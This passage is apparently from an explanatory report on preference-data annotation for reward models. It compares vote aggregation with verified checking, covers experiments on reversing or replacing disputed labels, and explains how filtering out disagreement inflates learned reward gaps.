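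The score of 46.5 also overstates the benefit of the checks. A label that three people chose has three explanations that others can approve, so the total number of approvals partly reflects the number of votes. Averaging the approvals per explanation removes this advantage and lowers the score to 42.2, barely above the 40.8 for the four annotators' original votes. Who did the work seems to have mattered more than whether they voted or checked. The crowd's votes were still useful for breaking ties.

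Checking has a clearer advantage when annotators can look things up. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* while building a reward model. People verified a small part of the public preference data they started with, and language models then labelled more comparisons, guided by similar verified examples. In an experiment on the first round of this process, the same annotators reviewed three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each set.

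| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| Plus labels from people who saw only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Plus labels from people who also had notes on the task and what users want | 72.1 |
| Plus labels from people who followed the full checking procedure | 74.2 |

The full procedure required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and to have a language model run any code. They could consult other language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Labels from this procedure produced a gain of 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points from ordinary labels. Before the experiment, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so chance could explain the 0.4-point gain but not the 3.2-point gain.

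Liu and colleagues didn't test whether several ordinary votes per comparison would have worked as well. A majority of eleven annotators who are each right 70% of the time is right 92% of the time, by the earlier calculation. One person with a search engine who is right 95% of the time is more accurate, and also cheaper if the check costs less than eleven votes.

The verified labels also improved the automatic ones. In a related experiment, selecting data with language models alone raised the average score by only 0.1 points, while showing the models similar examples that people had verified added 0.9 points. A developer could therefore pay for careful checks on a small set and use them to guide cheaper labeling of the rest. This should work for answers that are right or wrong, but a few verified examples can't show how a population divides on a matter of taste.

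### Replacing or removing disputed labels

A label known to be wrong is still useful, because in a choice between two responses it identifies the right one. Liu and colleagues found that reversing labels that had failed their checks worked better at every stage than discarding those comparisons. Their final model scored 85.8 on average when they trained it on 26 million selected comparisons, and 88.6 when they added reversed ones from the 14 million they had discarded. Reversing labels would do harm where opinion is divided. If 60% of people prefer A and a label for A is rejected because one reviewer prefers B, reversing it replaces a majority opinion with a minority one.

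Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, replaced disputed labels without collecting more human ratings. Four people had rated each computer-generated video. A video counted as agreed if all four gave the same rating, or if only one differed, by no more than one step. By this standard, 29% of the videos were disputed on whether the action matched the prompt and 43% on the quality of motion. The team trained a scoring model on the agreed videos and used its scores in place of the human ratings for the disputed ones.

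A reward model trained on the revised data was more accurate, but the test had only about 100 pairs of videos. Accuracy on action rose from 58.6% to 60.6%, which works out to two more correct pairs out of 99. Accuracy on motion rose from 65.7% to 71.7%, or six more pairs. Without tied pairs, the gains were two pairs on action and only one on motion, out of 66.

Zhai and colleagues also assume that high-disagreement ratings are unsuitable for training, without testing whether the raters made mistakes. If two people rate a video 2 and two rate it 4, the scoring model might give it a 3, which none of the four chose. The model learned only from videos on which people agreed, so it has no examples of divided ratings.

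Many developers remove disputed items, as HelpSteer2 did in its original release. This removes some bad labels, but it also exaggerates agreement on the items that remain. Suppose some comparisons split people 95 to 5 and others split them 60 to 40, and a developer keeps only those on which four annotators agree. About 81% of the 95-to-5 comparisons survive, but only 16% of the 60-to-40 ones. In the 60-to-40 comparisons that survive, annotators chose the more popular response 84% of the time instead of 60%. A Bradley-Terry model trained only on these would learn a reward gap of 1.6, four times the true gap of 0.4. A test set built with the same filter would not reveal the problem.

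Filtering also discards the comparisons that are easiest to repair. If a comparison has a clear answer and each annotator has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, four annotators will disagree 34% of the time. In most of those cases, three of the four are right, and a quick check would confirm their answer. The filter keeps any comparison that all four annotators got wrong.

Removing disputed items from the training set does less damage if the developer keeps the individual votes, as HelpSteer2 did, and can restore the items later.
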